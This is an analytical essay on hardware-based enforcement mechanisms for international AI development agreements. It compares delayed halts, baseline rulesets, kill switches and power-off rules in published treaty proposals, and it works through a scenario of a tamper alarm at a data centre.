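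A bandwidth limit that prevents training may be far too loose to prevent model theft. MIRI's draft treaty counts separate servers as one cluster if the connections between them exceed 25 gigabits per second in total. At that speed, someone could copy a 500-gigabyte model out of the building in under three minutes.

Slowing the accelerators gives the parties more time to investigate. At 1% of normal speed, 100,000 H100s would need about 12 days to reach 10²⁴ operations instead of 2.8 hours. But slowing does little to prevent theft, because copying a model takes almost no arithmetic. It may also harm a service that has to respond quickly as much as a halt would.

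### Halting after a delay

With a delayed halt, an alarm starts a countdown, and the accelerators stop when it ends unless enough of the parties object. Aarne and Petrie propose expiring firmware updates, which work similarly but over months.

The rules for objecting determine who controls the outcome. If the host can cancel the halt alone, it will do so whenever it is cheating. If the verifier must also agree, a hostile verifier can turn a false alarm into a stoppage by doing nothing. A neutral party could decide between them, but only if both sides trust it.

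The parties also have to agree on what the accelerators do if no message gets through. A saboteur could exploit a default of stopping by setting off an alarm and cutting the cable, but if the default is to keep running, the host can cut the cable to keep them running.

An intruder may control the module inside a broken enclosure, so the clock and the switch must be outside it. The delay must also suit the threat. A 24-hour delay is just short enough to interrupt a forbidden run on 10,000 H100s, but it is too long for one on 100,000 and useless against theft. To protect a model, the parties would have to combine the delayed halt with an immediate measure, such as erasing keys or cutting the building's external connection.

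### The baseline ruleset

A host would have less to fear from a halt if its essential services could continue. Petrie and colleagues propose a "baseline ruleset" of permissions that a module falls back on when its licence or current rules expire. They compare it to a bill of rights because nobody could revoke the permissions.

The baseline would allow any computation on a small enough cluster with little bandwidth to the outside. Aarne and Petrie would set the maximum size to match the computing power that malicious actors could obtain anyway, such as a small cluster of consumer chips. The baseline would also allow workloads that the authorities had signed as safe, even on larger clusters, which might include a hospital's diagnostic model or a common scientific simulation.

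With such a baseline, a rival that refused to sign a licence could stop the host's AI research but not its approved services. Aarne and Petrie think states might then accept rule changes by majority vote, since a state that disliked the new rules could fall back on the baseline. But they doubt that a major state would accept being shut out of frontier research indefinitely.

They also say the baseline would be "technically very challenging" to implement in early versions of flexHEG, although designers could perhaps add it later. One reason is that permissions nobody can revoke are hard to repair. If the authorities could force an update to fix a flaw in the baseline, they could also force one that removes its permissions, but without forced updates the flaw would remain on every device whose owner declines the fix.

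The module must also be able to detect the size of its cluster. MIRI's draft would leave clusters of up to 16 H100s unmonitored. If the baseline used the same limit, a fleet of 100,000 H100s would become 6,250 separate clusters, each needing two years to reach 10²⁴ operations. But if the host could secretly connect the clusters, it could use the whole fleet together again.

Choosing what to allow is difficult too. Petrie and Aarne point out that a generous baseline leaves little for the agreement to control, while a very restrictive one is almost the same as having none. Approving specific workloads is also risky, because a model that seems safe today may prove dangerous after its approval has become irrevocable. If states could approve workloads for themselves, they could undermine the international rules.

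A baseline works for an expired licence, when the module is still intact. After a break-in, the parties could not rely on the module to enforce the baseline.

### What published agreements choose

The eight agreement proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare include several of these intermediate controls:

| Control | Number of proposals that include it |
|---|---|
| Limits on the links between chips | 5 |
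| Kill switches | 4 |
| Approval by an authority before training | 4 |
| Offline licences in firmware | 3 |
| Limits on speed or numerical precision | 2 |

Limits on links are slightly more common than kill switches. The number of kill switches is hard to interpret because the term covers very different powers.

MIRI's draft treaty alone mentions two kinds. One is remote deactivation, which would let the treaty's Executive Council disable chips "if compliance cannot be verified". The Council's only initial members would be the United States and China, and it could take such action only by consensus, so neither could use this power against the other. The other kind is "mutual killswitches", which would let either country permanently shut off the other's clusters. The notes on withdrawal mention these as an option, but the draft does not adopt them.

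*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, also on the list, describes an enclosure that destroys a chip when it detects tampering, without anyone giving an order. The other two proposals, by Aguirre and by Miotti and colleagues, involve switches, but the comparison does not specify who would control them, what would trigger them or whether anyone could reverse the result.

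Al Ramiah and colleagues are not among the four, even though they propose hardware that could shut down large clusters remotely or automatically. The count is therefore not evidence that half of the proposals favour a module that stops accelerators on its own.

### MIRI's power-off rule

The main shutdown rule in MIRI's draft treaty requires the host to power hardware off when verification falls short. The rule does not depend on a module, and the treaty's technical body decides when it applies. It reflects the weak security of current chips, which MIRI thinks must be either monitored continuously on site or powered off until better technology is ready.

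Leaving the decision to people lets them consider maintenance records and other evidence that a tamper circuit cannot, and it gives a saboteur no automatic shutdown to trigger. The technical body can also choose a milder response, such as limiting the chips' speed, numerical precision or links to one another, or pausing a training run that shows worrying capabilities.

The weakness is that each member of the Executive Council can veto the technical body's decisions. Under this wording, the United States or China could block an order to power off its own data centres. Between these two rivals, the power-off rule would work much like a report backed by threats, because the other country would have to rely on its own responses. The draft allows these to range from sanctions to cyber operations and military strikes.

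The process may also be too slow. A state has 36 hours to acknowledge another state's concern and five days to clarify the situation. If the Council agrees to a special inspection of a suspected site, the host must grant access within 24 hours. MIRI chose short deadlines so that states would be more willing to wait for a ruling before acting alone. But 10,000 H100s could exceed the training limit in 28 hours, before the host had to acknowledge the concern.

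### Matching responses to triggers

The parties could choose a response according to how much they know and whether they can still trust the module. The following scheme is an example for isolated events, using the draft treaty's deadlines where they fit:

| Trigger | Response | Who can reverse it | How soon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broken seal | The module erases its secrets. A device outside the enclosure blocks its traffic out of the building. | Host and verifier together, after inspecting the enclosure and installing new keys | One to several days |
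| Lost signal | Nothing happens until the module misses three hourly reports. Other modules then exclude its accelerators from new large jobs. | The other modules, automatically, if the signal returns with complete records; otherwise inspectors | Minutes after the signal returns, or about a day with an inspection |
| Suspected violation | The module pauses the suspicious job and runs everything else. | The host, by changing the job; or both parties, after an explanation | At once if the host changes the job, or within five days |
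| Confirmed violation | The treaty body orders the host to power off the accelerators involved, and inspectors check that they stay off. | The treaty body, with both parties' consent | Weeks or months, once the host accepts closer monitoring |

A broken seal gets a faster response than a suspected violation because an intruder may soon control the module. The response is still reversible, since most seal alarms will probably be false. For a confirmed violation, the parties have already established what happened, so a longer stoppage carries less risk of punishing an honest host.

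The agreement would need a stricter rule for many events at once. If all 100,000 H100s in a fleet stopped reporting, waiting for three missed reports would give the host enough time to exceed the training limit. The parties could agree to cut the links between servers as soon as a certain number of modules stopped reporting. A power fault or a bad update could also stop that many modules from reporting, so this response should be easy to reverse too.

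### A seal alarm at 02:00

Suppose a jointly monitored data centre is training a model on 100,000 accelerators, with eight in each enclosure and inspectors from both sides on site. At 02:00, the mesh in one enclosure's wall gives an abnormal reading. The data centre could have one of three policies:

- **Report-only:** The module sends an alarm, and everything keeps running.
- **Delayed halt:** The module sends an alarm, and a switch outside the enclosure stops the eight accelerators after 24 hours unless both sides cancel the halt.
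- **Immediate disablement:** The module erases its secrets and destroys the eight accelerators within milliseconds.

If the cause is a faulty sensor, the day might go like this:

| Time | Report-only | Delayed halt | Immediate disablement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 02:00 | The job continues | The job continues and the clock starts | The job stalls for ten minutes, and eight accelerators are beyond repair |
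| 09:00 | Inspectors find the wall intact | Inspectors find the wall intact | Inspectors find the wall intact but the circuits burnt |
| 15:00 | Tests reproduce the fault, and the host plans a repair | Tests reproduce the fault, and both sides cancel the halt | The damage may prevent a conclusive test |

By the earlier estimates, immediate disablement costs the host about $480,000 and is worth this risk only if it would prevent about $50 million more harm than a report would in a real attack.

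The delayed halt costs little more than the report, even if the verifier refuses to cancel it. The host has a day to save the job and bring in a spare server, so it can avoid most of the $159,000 cost of an unexpected stall. It then loses about $1,800 for each day the eight accelerators are idle.

Now suppose the alarm is real, and a bribed technician is drilling into the enclosure to copy a 500-gigabyte model. The copying begins at 02:03 and finishes by 02:10. Under the report-only policy, guards who arrive at 02:15 may catch the technician, but they are too late to prevent the theft. The delayed halt is also too late, because it stops the accelerators almost 24 hours after the theft.

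Immediate disablement prevents the theft if it acts before the technician can reach the data. However, it protects the model by erasing the module's secrets, not by disabling the accelerators. Either of the other policies could include the same erasure and leave the accelerators usable. With the faulty sensor, erasing the memory would have stalled the job but cost about a third as much as immediate disablement.

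The result is different if the host has decided to leave the agreement. Suppose the 02:00 alarm is the first of 1,250, as the host's engineers open enclosures to free 10,000 H100s. Under the report-only policy, the other side learns of this within minutes and can respond the same day, but the host keeps the accelerators. A halt due 24 hours after the alarm would come about four hours before the accelerators could reach 10²⁴ operations, but the host controls the building and could bypass the switch.

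Erasing secrets would not stop this host either, because it can begin a new training run without the old keys or the old model. Immediately disabling the 10,000 accelerators, worth $400 million at the price assumed earlier, could keep the host from using them, but only if the mechanism worked before engineers could defeat it.
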